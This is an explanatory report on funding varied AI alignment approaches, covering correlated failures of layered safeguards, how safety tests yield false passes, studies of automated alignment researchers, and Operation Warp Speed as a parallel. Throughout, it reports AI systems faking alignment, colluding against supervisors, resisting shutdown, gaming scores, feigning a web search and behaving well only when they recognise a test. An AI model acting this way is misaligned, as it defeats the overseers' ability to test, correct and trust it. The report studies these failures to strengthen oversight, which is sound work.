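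According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, AI safety will not come from one brilliant idea and will need defence in depth. If that's right, a funder should care more about whether methods fail in different cases than about finding a single winner.

Dung and Mai illustrate why correlation between failures matters with ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and the developer would be better off with a single protection that fails 1 percent of the time.

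Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, treats the case of two barriers and one common cause. Let c be the chance that the common cause defeats both barriers, and let q₁ and q₂ be their chances of failing independently when it is absent. The chance that both fail is

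c + (1 − c)q₁q₂.

If two barriers each fail independently 1 percent of the time, both fail once in 10,000 cases. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 cases makes joint failure eleven times as likely. In Dung and Mai's example, a common cause in 1 percent of cases would raise the joint failure rate of ten layers from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred, and an eleventh layer would change almost nothing. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for protecting generative AI systems, includes a proof that adding layers cannot bring the guaranteed limit on joint failure below the chance of the common cause. The remedy is to make the common cause less likely, for example by using layers with different training data, suppliers or kinds of input.

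A misaligned system might also look for gaps in the protections. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues for stacking many alignment methods, but concedes that its weakest assumption is that the methods fail independently, since a sufficiently powerful system might defeat every layer at once. The paper responds that the system would not know exactly which protections its developers had used. That response is weaker if AI systems help to design the protections or can read the research behind them.

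Some methods are also incompatible. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering can largely be combined, since all four fit current training. Iterated amplification loses its safety argument if a developer applies it to an already trained text predictor, because the model already has abilities that nobody supervised. Dung and Mai think that only substantial experiments could show whether Scientist AI fits into current training.

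A method that can't be combined with the others may still be useful as a backup. Dung and Mai give the example of systems that begin to resist being shut down. If that became a serious problem, developers would benefit from having a different training method ready that makes such resistance less likely.

### Dung and Mai's comparison

Dung and Mai released their analysis in October 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. For each of their seven approaches, they asked whether each of seven conditions would leave a non-negligible chance that the approach fails to provide safety. They chose conditions that could affect very different methods and left out weaknesses specific to one method, such as the possibility that falsehoods are as easy to defend in a debate as truths.

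One of the conditions is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a safe method imposes on them. An extreme example would be a rule to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be safe but which few developers would accept. These are the results in their table:

| Condition | Approaches that may fail | Unclear |
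|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude against the people supervising them | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
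| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training turns dangerous in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai based these judgements on how each method works and on earlier research. They say the collusion condition doesn't apply to human feedback because no AI system does the rating. They expect human feedback to fail at very high capability because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which ones are true. AI feedback avoids that limit, but nobody had shown that it works when the rating system is much weaker than the one it rates, so a sudden jump in capability could defeat it. Weak-to-strong training has a similar problem, since each generation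 of systems has to supervise the next.

Debate handles deception well because mathematical results show that, under idealised assumptions, honest debaters can win. It still needs a human judge, and Dung and Mai compare a person judging far more intelligent debaters to a gorilla judging a debate between people. Representation engineering needs no raters and may detect the internal patterns behind broad misbehaviour, but training against those patterns could teach a system to hide its deception better. Scientist AI should have no motive to deceive, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future.

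Dung and Mai sort the approaches into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have a low safety tax when added to current training, but they share almost all their failure modes. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failure modes but have a high safety tax. Debate and representation engineering have a moderate safety tax, and each can work in many cases where the other fails.

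In the table, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training may fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback under five of the six, so a developer who combines all three could still see all of them fail under those five. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, dangerous behaviour in new situations. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair with no condition in common, even if every unclear entry counts as a failure.

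The safety tax differs from the other conditions because a cheap method can catch problems that an expensive one misses, but it can't lower the expensive one's cost. If debate turns out to cost too much, a company that planned to combine it with representation engineering will have only representation engineering.

The table also disagrees with the surrounding text in a few places. In the table, deception and collusion don't cause iterated amplification to fail, but the text warns that AI systems working on separate parts of a task might deceive and collude. If the text is right, iterated amplification may fail under four conditions instead of two. For Scientist AI, the table marks the effect of capability growth as unclear, but the text counts it as a failure. Representation engineering has a low cost in the detailed analysis and a moderate one in the conclusions, which also omit its weakness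 in new situations. These differences narrow the advantage of iterated amplification but don't change the finding about the low-cost methods.

A larger limitation is that all the entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, not measurements. They call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and say their lists are not exhaustive. An entry doesn't show how likely a method is to fail, so a 5 percent chance looks the same as a 60 percent chance. The conditions have no probabilities either, although one likely condition may matter more than five unlikely ones. The table is useful for spotting possible shared failures, but nobody can calculate a correlation from it.

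Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded programmes may be better placed than companies to develop Scientist AI, because companies fear falling behind. They also recommend more research on why good behaviour in training does or doesn't carry over to new situations, since this affects six of the seven approaches, and on fitting debate into current training and adding representation engineering.

There has been some progress on debate since then. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) combined debate with AI feedback to discourage reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing the task well. In one test, the answering model was told to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and the model went back to solving problems correctly. In another, the judge was weakened and the critic was also told to misbehave. Answers still reached about the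 same peak accuracy, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and other flaws despite training, and the judge believed it. So debate can work with at least one current method, but a weak judge remains a problem for both methods.

### Measurements of joint failure in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Dung and Mai or an experimental test of their table. The closest evidence concerns safeguards that check a finished system and AI models that answer the same questions.

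Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for AI agents, systems that take actions such as running commands. Developers often check each action with fixed rules and one or more AI judges, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Yang collected 560 actions that the safeguards should block. Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.1 percent of the time, but both missed 5.2 percent of the actions. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent, and the rules and one judge both missed 1.3 percent, almost exactly what independence predicts.

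The comparison suggests that adding a different kind of layer helps more than adding another of the same kind. By Yang's stricter count, two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to about 2. A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that stacks of three judges had let through.

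There are two reasons for caution in applying these results. First, on a set of unfamiliar cases, where every layer missed most of what it should have caught, the failures of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between full dependence and independence. Second, nobody in the experiment was deliberately trying to get past both layers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven stacked safeguards for language models against deliberate attacks. They could not show that any pair failed independently, and much of the overlap arose because some cases were harder for every safeguard.

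Redundant systems can fail together on difficult cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A recent replication, which has not yet been peer reviewed, used 48 programs written by five AI coding agents running on 23 models and also found substantial common failure.

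Shared mistakes among AI models matter most for approaches in which one AI system judges another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, after allowing for chance, using 38 models and ten sets of test questions. To estimate how differently two models produce text, they compared the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, using a compression program to detect shared patterns. Agreement on wrong answers fell by about half from the most similar pairs to the most different, from 0.167 to 0.086 on a scale where zero means chance. It barely changed with how much the models' answers differed in meaning.

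Even the most different pairs of models shared more mistakes than chance would produce, so a judge from another company is only partly independent. The correlation between pairs of models is also modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that differ more makes a combined system safer.

These experiments measure how often current safeguards or models fail on the same case. Most of the conditions in Dung and Mai's table are of a different kind. If future systems learn to pretend to be aligned early in training, the problem could affect every test case at once, and today's experiments might not detect it. Good results on present systems are therefore weak evidence about the 30 percent ceiling in the earlier calculation. The experiments can still rule out some combinations, because layers that fail together now are unlikely to become independent later.

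### Do competing teams choose projects that are too alike?

Funders have some influence over how often the approaches fail together, because they choose which projects to fund. Whether they need to use that influence depends on which projects researchers would choose without them. Dasgupta and Maskin studied that choice for teams competing to solve the same problem.

In their main model, two teams each pick a project from a line. The closer together the projects are, the more correlated their results. Unusual projects, near the ends of the line, cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. Under these rules, the teams choose projects closer together than would be best for society.

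Competing teams may choose approaches that fail together because each team gets only part of the benefit of being different. Suppose two teams compete for a prize and split it if both succeed. One has chosen a popular approach with a 10 percent chance of success. The other can copy it, so that both succeed or both fail, or try an unrelated approach with a 5 percent chance. If it copies, it expects 5 percent of the prize, half of 10 percent. If it tries the unrelated approach, it expects 4.75 percent, because it would sometimes have to share. It therefore copies, and the chance that anyone solves the problem is 10 percent instead of 14.5 percent.

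Dasgupta and Maskin get the same result in a version where projects either succeed or fail, the teams may dislike risk, and the winner may not capture the whole benefit to society. They conclude that academics are less independent than people imagine and work on projects that are far too similar. In their analysis, competition can also push teams to spend too much, so they do not claim that there is too little competitive research overall.

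In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems doing alignment research proposed 1,601 methods for fixing known faults in language models. For each fault, they converged on one type of training that was already prominent in the literature. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98 percent of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The systems probably converged because they drew on the same literature, not because they were competing for a prize. Either cause makes a portfolio less varied, so adding more automated researchers of this kind may add few new chances of success.

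A funder outside the competition has no stake in which team wins, so it can count the full benefit of a different approach. In the example above, it could pay the second team slightly more than the 0.25 percent of the prize that the team loses by choosing the unrelated approach. In alignment, this would mean giving less weight to how strong a proposal is on its own and more to whether it would still work if companies' current methods failed. Dasgupta and Maskin note that governments can influence the amount of parallel research directly through public money or indirectly through incentives such as patent length.

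In their model, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that only the best result has value, and they explicitly set aside independent confirmation of a discovery. But if a developer can use several methods together, a second successful method is also valuable as long as it fails in different cases, and this strengthens the argument for variety. Confirmation is a reason to fund some duplication, because a positive result in alignment is hard to trust until another team repeats it. The teams in the model also know how similar their projects are, while alignment funders have to guess.

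Outside funders can also recreate the problem, even if they are independent of the companies. If applicants propose what they think reviewers already like, the funder will receive similar projects to choose from. Dung and Mai ask researchers to consider which failure conditions their proposals share with others. A funder could ask all applicants which assumptions, if false, would make their project fail, and compare the answers across the portfolio before deciding. This would take little effort, but applicants can name only the assumptions they know they are making.

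## How would anyone know which approach had worked?

A funder who backs approaches that don't all fail in the same way may end up with one that works, but it is useful only if the developer can tell it from the ones that don't. Telling them apart by testing is harder than it sounds.

Suppose ten approaches each produce a candidate method, and on average one of the ten is safe. The developer's safety test passes 90 percent of safe methods and 20 percent of unsafe ones. On average, 0.9 safe methods (90 percent of one) and 1.8 unsafe ones (20 percent of nine) pass. So only one in three methods that pass is safe, and the rest are false passes.

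In general, if a share p of the candidates work, and the test passes good methods with chance s and bad ones with chance f, the chance that a passing method is good is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. A hundred candidates would give 9 true passes and 18 false ones. This table shows what happens if the developer adopts one of the passing methods at random:

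| Approaches funded | At least one works | Developer adopts one that works | Developer adopts a false pass | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 67% | under 1% |

Going from ten approaches to twenty raises the chance that a working method exists by 23 percentage points, but the chance that the developer adopts one by only about one point. It also makes it more likely that a method that doesn't work will pass testing when otherwise nothing would have passed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats these as separate ways for a research programme to fail. Researchers who find no solution know the problem is unsolved, while those whose work contains undetected errors go on to build the next system believing that they have aligned it.

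Adopting a method that passes this test is worthwhile only if the value of adopting a working method is more than twice the harm from relying on a false pass, both compared with having no method. This is true however many approaches the funder supported.

A second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, leaves an average of 0.81 good methods and 0.36 bad ones out of ten, so 69 percent of the methods that pass both tests are good. The chance of adopting a working method rises from 32 to 49 percent, and the chance of adopting a bad one falls from 64 to 22 percent. But each test also rejects a tenth of the good methods and takes time that a developer under competitive pressure may not want to spend.

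Independence matters as much among the tests as among the approaches. In Yang's experiment with safeguards, one AI judge missed about half of the actions that another had missed. If a second alignment test passed half of the bad methods that had passed the first, a method that passed both would have only a 47 percent chance of being good.

### Choosing the highest score

The highest score in a test of several methods is usually too high, because the winner tends to have been lucky as well as good, and testing more methods makes the overestimate larger. If every method's true score is 50, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten will score about 58 on average and the best of 150 about 63.

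Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes this kind of luck. It doesn't help if the method scores well because of a flaw in the test, since the flaw will still be there. To catch that, the developer needs a different kind of test, preferably one that nobody used to choose the winner.

### What today's tests can miss

Alignment researchers mostly rely on substitutes for the outcome they care about, whereas vaccine researchers can count how many people fall ill. They use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks, and automated audits, in which one AI system holds conversations designed to draw bad behaviour from another. They also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

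One weakness of safety tests is that their questions seldom resemble ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well OpenAI's tests had forecast the behaviour of its GPT-5 models after release. One standard set consists of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent, this set predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

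Their alternative was to take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last answer and have the new model write it instead. On the same comparison, this method predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it underestimated the rate of one misbehaviour by a factor of 21. In that misbehaviour, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

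Rare failures are even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at all is about 10 percent.

Reading a model's reasoning can expose misbehavior only if the reasoning contains evidence of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable broadly deployed model at the time, is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra was better aligned overall in the company's tests, but six days after release OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

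### The study of automated alignment researchers

The largest recent attempt to test many candidate methods used AI agents as the researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues, came out in August 2026. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and worked on ten faults in small language models:

- sycophancy: giving way to a user's false belief
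- jailbreaks: complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised
- prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- power seeking: taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage
- deception: stating something the model has shown it knows to be false
- hallucination: making claims that the source it was given doesn't support
- social bias: letting a person's demographic group shape the answer
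- privacy violation: revealing personal information where it shouldn't
- reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty: answering confidently when it doesn't know

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way of training the model, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. They could see one another's results.

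For each fault the researchers chose three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on just one. They threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

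The researchers kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on these hidden benchmarks for all ten faults. They also ran a final test with Anthropic's Petri, an automated auditing tool that played no part in choosing the winning methods, and tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains mostly held. Methods that the agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not carry over, which supports using several benchmarks.

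For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, and a paper on one of the ten faults, contributed 30 ideas covering seven faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score for two days and the people couldn't. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is biased upwards. The geometric mean probably widened the gap, since a one-time idea that missed even one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage.

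Anthropic's summary emphasizes the deception results, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the people closed 20 percent. The agents' best method did 20 percent better than the people's best. The study also doesn't include the most experienced people at the leading companies, who might do better with more time and resources.

A further experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Here the Petri audits were both the target and the final score, so the result had no independent check, unlike those of the main experiments. No one tested whether the gains in either experiment survive extensive further training on other tasks.

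### How many cheap trials to run

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If each trial has a 10 percent chance of success and a success is worth 100 times the cost of a trial, the stopping rule for independent approaches gives 22 trials. If the cost of a trial fell in the same proportion as those hourly rates and the value of a success stayed the same, the rule would give 57.

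That assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that one in fifty bad methods gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the test, that good methods always outscore the other bad ones, and that the developer adopts the top scorer. The last column adds a different test that catches nine in ten of the methods that exploit the flaw and rejects no good methods.

| Methods tried | Top scorer works, one test | Top scorer works, two tests |
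|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 64% |
| 18 | 62% | 82% |
| 50 | 40% | 91% |
| 150 | 7% | 76% |

With one test, the best number of methods to try is 18, even if trials are free. Beyond that, each new method is more likely to exploit the flaw in the test than to be the first that works. A second test raises the best number to 39 and the chance of success at that number to 92 percent. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. As long as some bad methods can beat the good ones on the test, adding trials eventually lowers the chance of success, and a better test allows more trials before that happens.

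Flaws of this kind do turn up. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents working on weak-to-strong training recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by using a weaker supervisor, against 23 percent for methods that two of the researchers had tuned for a week. The run cost about $18,000. But the agents found shortcuts in the data and the scoring that none of the researchers had predicted. When the team tried one of the better ideas (not the top scorer) on a production model, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

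In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. Most of these were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score, a clear example of the selection problem. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its fault.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing the tests. This seems right for faults that people can already measure, and a funder with cheap agents should probably spend much of the saving on new tests. The conclusion is less useful for approaches such as debate or Scientist AI, where the main doubt is about systems that don't exist yet and agents have nothing to score their results against.

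Cheap trials also add less variety than one might expect from their number. Wen and colleagues' agents converged on a few kinds of method unless each started from a different direction, which led to faster progress and better final scores. The August study found no such benefit from assigning different human ideas, so it isn't clear how much a funder can gain this way.

### When models recognise the test

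All of this assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that can tell testing from use might behave well only during tests.

Current models can often tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of both and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76 to 89 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Williams and colleagues got a starker result with GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations.

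Those models were asked directly, and what models mention unprompted is a poor guide to what they notice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked afterwards, identified 45.5 percent of tests, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5, while the rate of raising the subject unprompted fell from 11 to 2.3 percent. Anthropic says that awareness of being tested is significant in its later Mythos 5 model and doesn't always appear in the written reasoning.

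Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as Li and colleagues note, because it may behave badly in a simulation that it believes has no consequences.

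Nobody has measured how often a bad method passes because its system recognises the test. Suppose that, in the earlier example, three in ten bad methods produce a system that recognises the test and always behaves well for that reason. The test still passes 20 percent of the other bad methods, so the false-pass rate rises from 20 to 44 percent, and fewer than one in five passing methods are good.

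A second test, which had raised the figure from 33 to 69 percent, now raises it only to 22 percent if the system recognises that test too. A third test lowers it slightly, to 21 percent, because by then no recognisable test can catch nearly all of the remaining bad methods, and each test still rejects some good ones.

Making tests more realistic should help more than adding tests of the same kind. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. On the alignment tests, it reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored more than 500 times as often as in real use. But the simulations depend on what people asked of earlier models, so they can't show how a system would act with abilities or access that no earlier model had.

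## What did the vaccine programmes of 1955 and 2020 show?

Vaccine trials measure illness directly, so vaccine programmes show what parallel funding can do when telling a good candidate from a bad one is not the main difficulty. In 2020 the US government backed six COVID-19 vaccines at once and required a regulator's authorisation before any could be given to the public. In 1955 it licensed five makers of polio vaccine in a single afternoon, and within two weeks some of their vaccine was paralysing children.

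### The six candidates of Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of its health and defence departments, on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues write in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more.

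According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials looked for vaccine candidates that had good laboratory or early clinical data, would be ready for large trials between July and November 2020, and used a technology that could deliver more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They spread their choices across three technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that cells use to make a protein from the virus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the protein itself, with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. Only the protein technology had a track record in licensed vaccines.

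The contract values below are the ones the government announced during 2020, including money for development. They add up to about $10.8 billion.

| Candidate | Technology | Announced contracts | Position in January 2021 | What became of it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95B | Authorised in December | Full licence in August 2021 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5B | Authorised in December | Full licence in January 2022 |
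| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1.5B | Large trials | Authorised in February 2021, restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots, later withdrawn |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2B | Large trials | Never authorised, though widely used elsewhere |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6B | Large trials | Authorised in July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | up to $2.1B | Early trials, after a weak response in older people | Never authorised |

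Four of the six eventually passed, but Novavax's vaccine arrived a year and a half after the first two. Officials had also planned for a fourth technology, a weakened virus that copies itself in the body, but never announced a candidate that used it. Merck was developing two vaccines of that kind and dropped both in January 2021 after weak results in early trials.

Later orders raised the cost, and the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. D'Souza and colleagues give $18 billion as the usual figure for the whole programme, but some officials put it at $26–30 billion.

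The money bought speed and scale. The economics blog Marginal Revolution stressed in *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) that it did not produce any scientific discoveries, because the main ideas behind mRNA vaccines were decades old. D’Souza and colleagues place mRNA vaccines just before the pandemic at about six or seven on the nine-step scale that US agencies use to rate how mature a technology is. Debate and Scientist AI would probably score much lower, so a similar sum spent on them in a year would buy less.

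### How many candidates were worth backing?

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) built a model for this choice in *Preparing for a Pandemic*. In their model, a vaccine succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. These are their estimates for August 2020:

| Level | Chance that nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Any vaccine against this virus is feasible | 90% |
| The technology works | 80% for established technologies and viral vectors, 60% for mRNA, 40% for DNA |
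| The subtype of that technology works | 80% |
| The individual candidate works | 50% in phase 3 (the large final trials), 32% in phase 2, 23% in phase 1, 14% before human trials |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a candidate's individual chance of success. A viral-vector vaccine in phase 3 had a 28.8 percent chance (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), and an mRNA vaccine at the same stage had a 21.6 percent chance. Success here includes making the vaccine at scale in time, so these figures are lower than the chance of passing a trial.

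Failures at the upper levels are shared. If mRNA doesn't work, every mRNA candidate fails, and if no vaccine can work, every candidate fails. The chance of at least one success therefore never exceeds 90 percent. The earlier example of a shared assumption had the same kind of limit, but a much lower one.

D'Souza and colleagues used these estimates to show why the four strongest candidates don't make the best group of four. Three of them used inactivated (killed) virus. If their failures were independent, the four would have a 74.3 percent chance of at least one success, but the model gives 63.1 percent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises that to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine is less likely to work than the one it replaces.

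The model also gives a rough value for the portfolio that the government actually chose. Suppose that AstraZeneca and the two mRNA vaccines count as phase 3 in August 2020, Janssen and Novavax as phase 2 and Sanofi/GSK as not yet in human trials, and that the two vaccines in each technology share a subtype. The chance of at least one success is then 66 percent, against 73 percent if the six were independent. A seventh candidate in phase 3 would have raised it to 70 percent if it had been another viral-vector vaccine of the same subtype, and to 73 percent if it had used inactivated virus. Each had the same 28.8 percent chance on its own. (The leading inactivated vaccines were Chinese, so Washington probably had no realistic way to buy one.)

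D'Souza and colleagues reproduce a list of 20 vaccine candidates ranked by how much each adds to the chance of at least one success. The seventh raises that chance from 74.5 to 77.0 percent, and the twentieth adds 0.2 percentage points. Whether such small gains are worth buying depends on the value of a success. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that having factories ready three months early saved the US about $390 billion. If a success were worth only that much, the seventh candidate would be worth nearly $10 billion and the twentieth less than $1 billion. At an average cost of $3 billion per candidate, the government should then have stopped at about 12. D'Souza and colleagues value the American lives saved in the first ten months at $2.7 trillion. At that value the twentieth candidate is worth about $5 billion, more than the average cost, so buying it makes sense.

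The full model in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) recommends 27 vaccine candidates for the United States, at more than three times the $18 billion that the government spent on six. Half the recommended budget would have paid for 18 candidates and brought 84 percent of the expected benefit. If factory capacity had cost four times as much, the model would have recommended 12 candidates.

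Part of the reason for recommending so many vaccine candidates doesn't apply to alignment. Each successful vaccine adds its own factories, so vaccination finishes sooner. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that the recommended capacity would have let the US finish by March 2021, four months earlier than they projected from the actual investments. A second working alignment method brings no comparable gain unless developers can use it together with the first.

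When Ahuja and colleagues increased the correlation within subtypes as a check, the recommended number for the US rose from 27 to 30, whereas in the earlier example shared failures lowered the number of approaches worth funding. Part of the explanation is that a vaccine buyer could turn to other subtypes, while the approaches in the earlier example all needed the same assumption. But Ahuja and colleagues also doubled the chance of failure at the subtype level and halved it at the candidate level. They did this to keep each vaccine's overall chance of success the same, but by their own figures it raises the chance for an established vaccine from 28.8 to 32.4 percent in phase 3 and from 18.4 to 28.5 percent in phase 2, so some of the extra candidates may reflect better odds.

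In hindsight, Ahuja and colleagues' model looks pessimistic. They had expected several outright failures, but by January 2021 they could name only one among the vaccines with substantial backing. It was a University of Queensland vaccine, and Australia had ordered 51 million doses for $1 billion before it emerged that recipients could falsely test positive for HIV. Ahuja and colleagues concede that the good result may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation, and one pandemic can't settle which. They were also advocates, since Athey and others had publicly called for spending $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates, and Coefficient Giving paid for part of the group's work.

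### One protein behind all six vaccines

The virus uses its spike protein to enter human cells, and all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise that protein. Using three technologies to present the same target protected the programme if one technology failed, but a mutation in the spike could weaken all six vaccines at once.

This happened in part when Omicron, a heavily mutated variant, spread at the end of 2021 and infected many vaccinated people, although the vaccines still protected much better against severe illness. D'Souza and colleagues write that officials knew such mutations were likely and chose not to fund vaccines with a second target, which would have been harder for the virus to escape. They tentatively defend that decision, because a more ambitious design might have delayed the first doses, and each day of the pandemic cost the US an estimated $26 billion.

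The choice was reasonable for a programme that needed a vaccine within months, but it was only a partial hedge. Funding several alignment methods would also be only a partial hedge if they all depended on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

The six companies also relied on the same suppliers. GAO found shortages of reagents, glass vials and plants able to fill them, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to arrive within a week. Skilled staff were also scarce, and the programme asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control at two plants. By the end of January 2021 the two companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they had contracted to deliver by the end of March.

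### Financial risk and safety testing

Vaccine developers usually finish one phase of trials before paying for the next, and build large factories only after the vaccine has passed. Two of the companies told GAO they do this partly to limit their financial risk, because later phases are expensive. A government willing to risk the money could therefore avoid much of the delay and still keep the tests.

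Athey and colleagues illustrate the gain from building factories during trials with a pandemic that costs the world $1 trillion a month. If a factory and a trial each take three months, building during the trial ends the pandemic three months sooner and saves $3 trillion. If the vaccine fails, the government has wasted the money it spent on the factory. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started production at commercial scale.

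The trials overlapped as well. Every company that reached phase 3 began it before completing phase 1. One told GAO that it reviewed its data and started moving to phase 3 in three weeks, a step that might normally take six months. But all six companies collected early safety and immune-response data from a small number of people before starting large trials.

Financial and safety risks weren't completely separate. At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying on results from other vaccines made with the same technology. One company didn't look for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more than they needed. The first authorisations were based on about two months of follow-up, whereas a full licence typically needs at least six. GAO notes that most side effects appear within six weeks, so the shorter period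 was a calculated risk.

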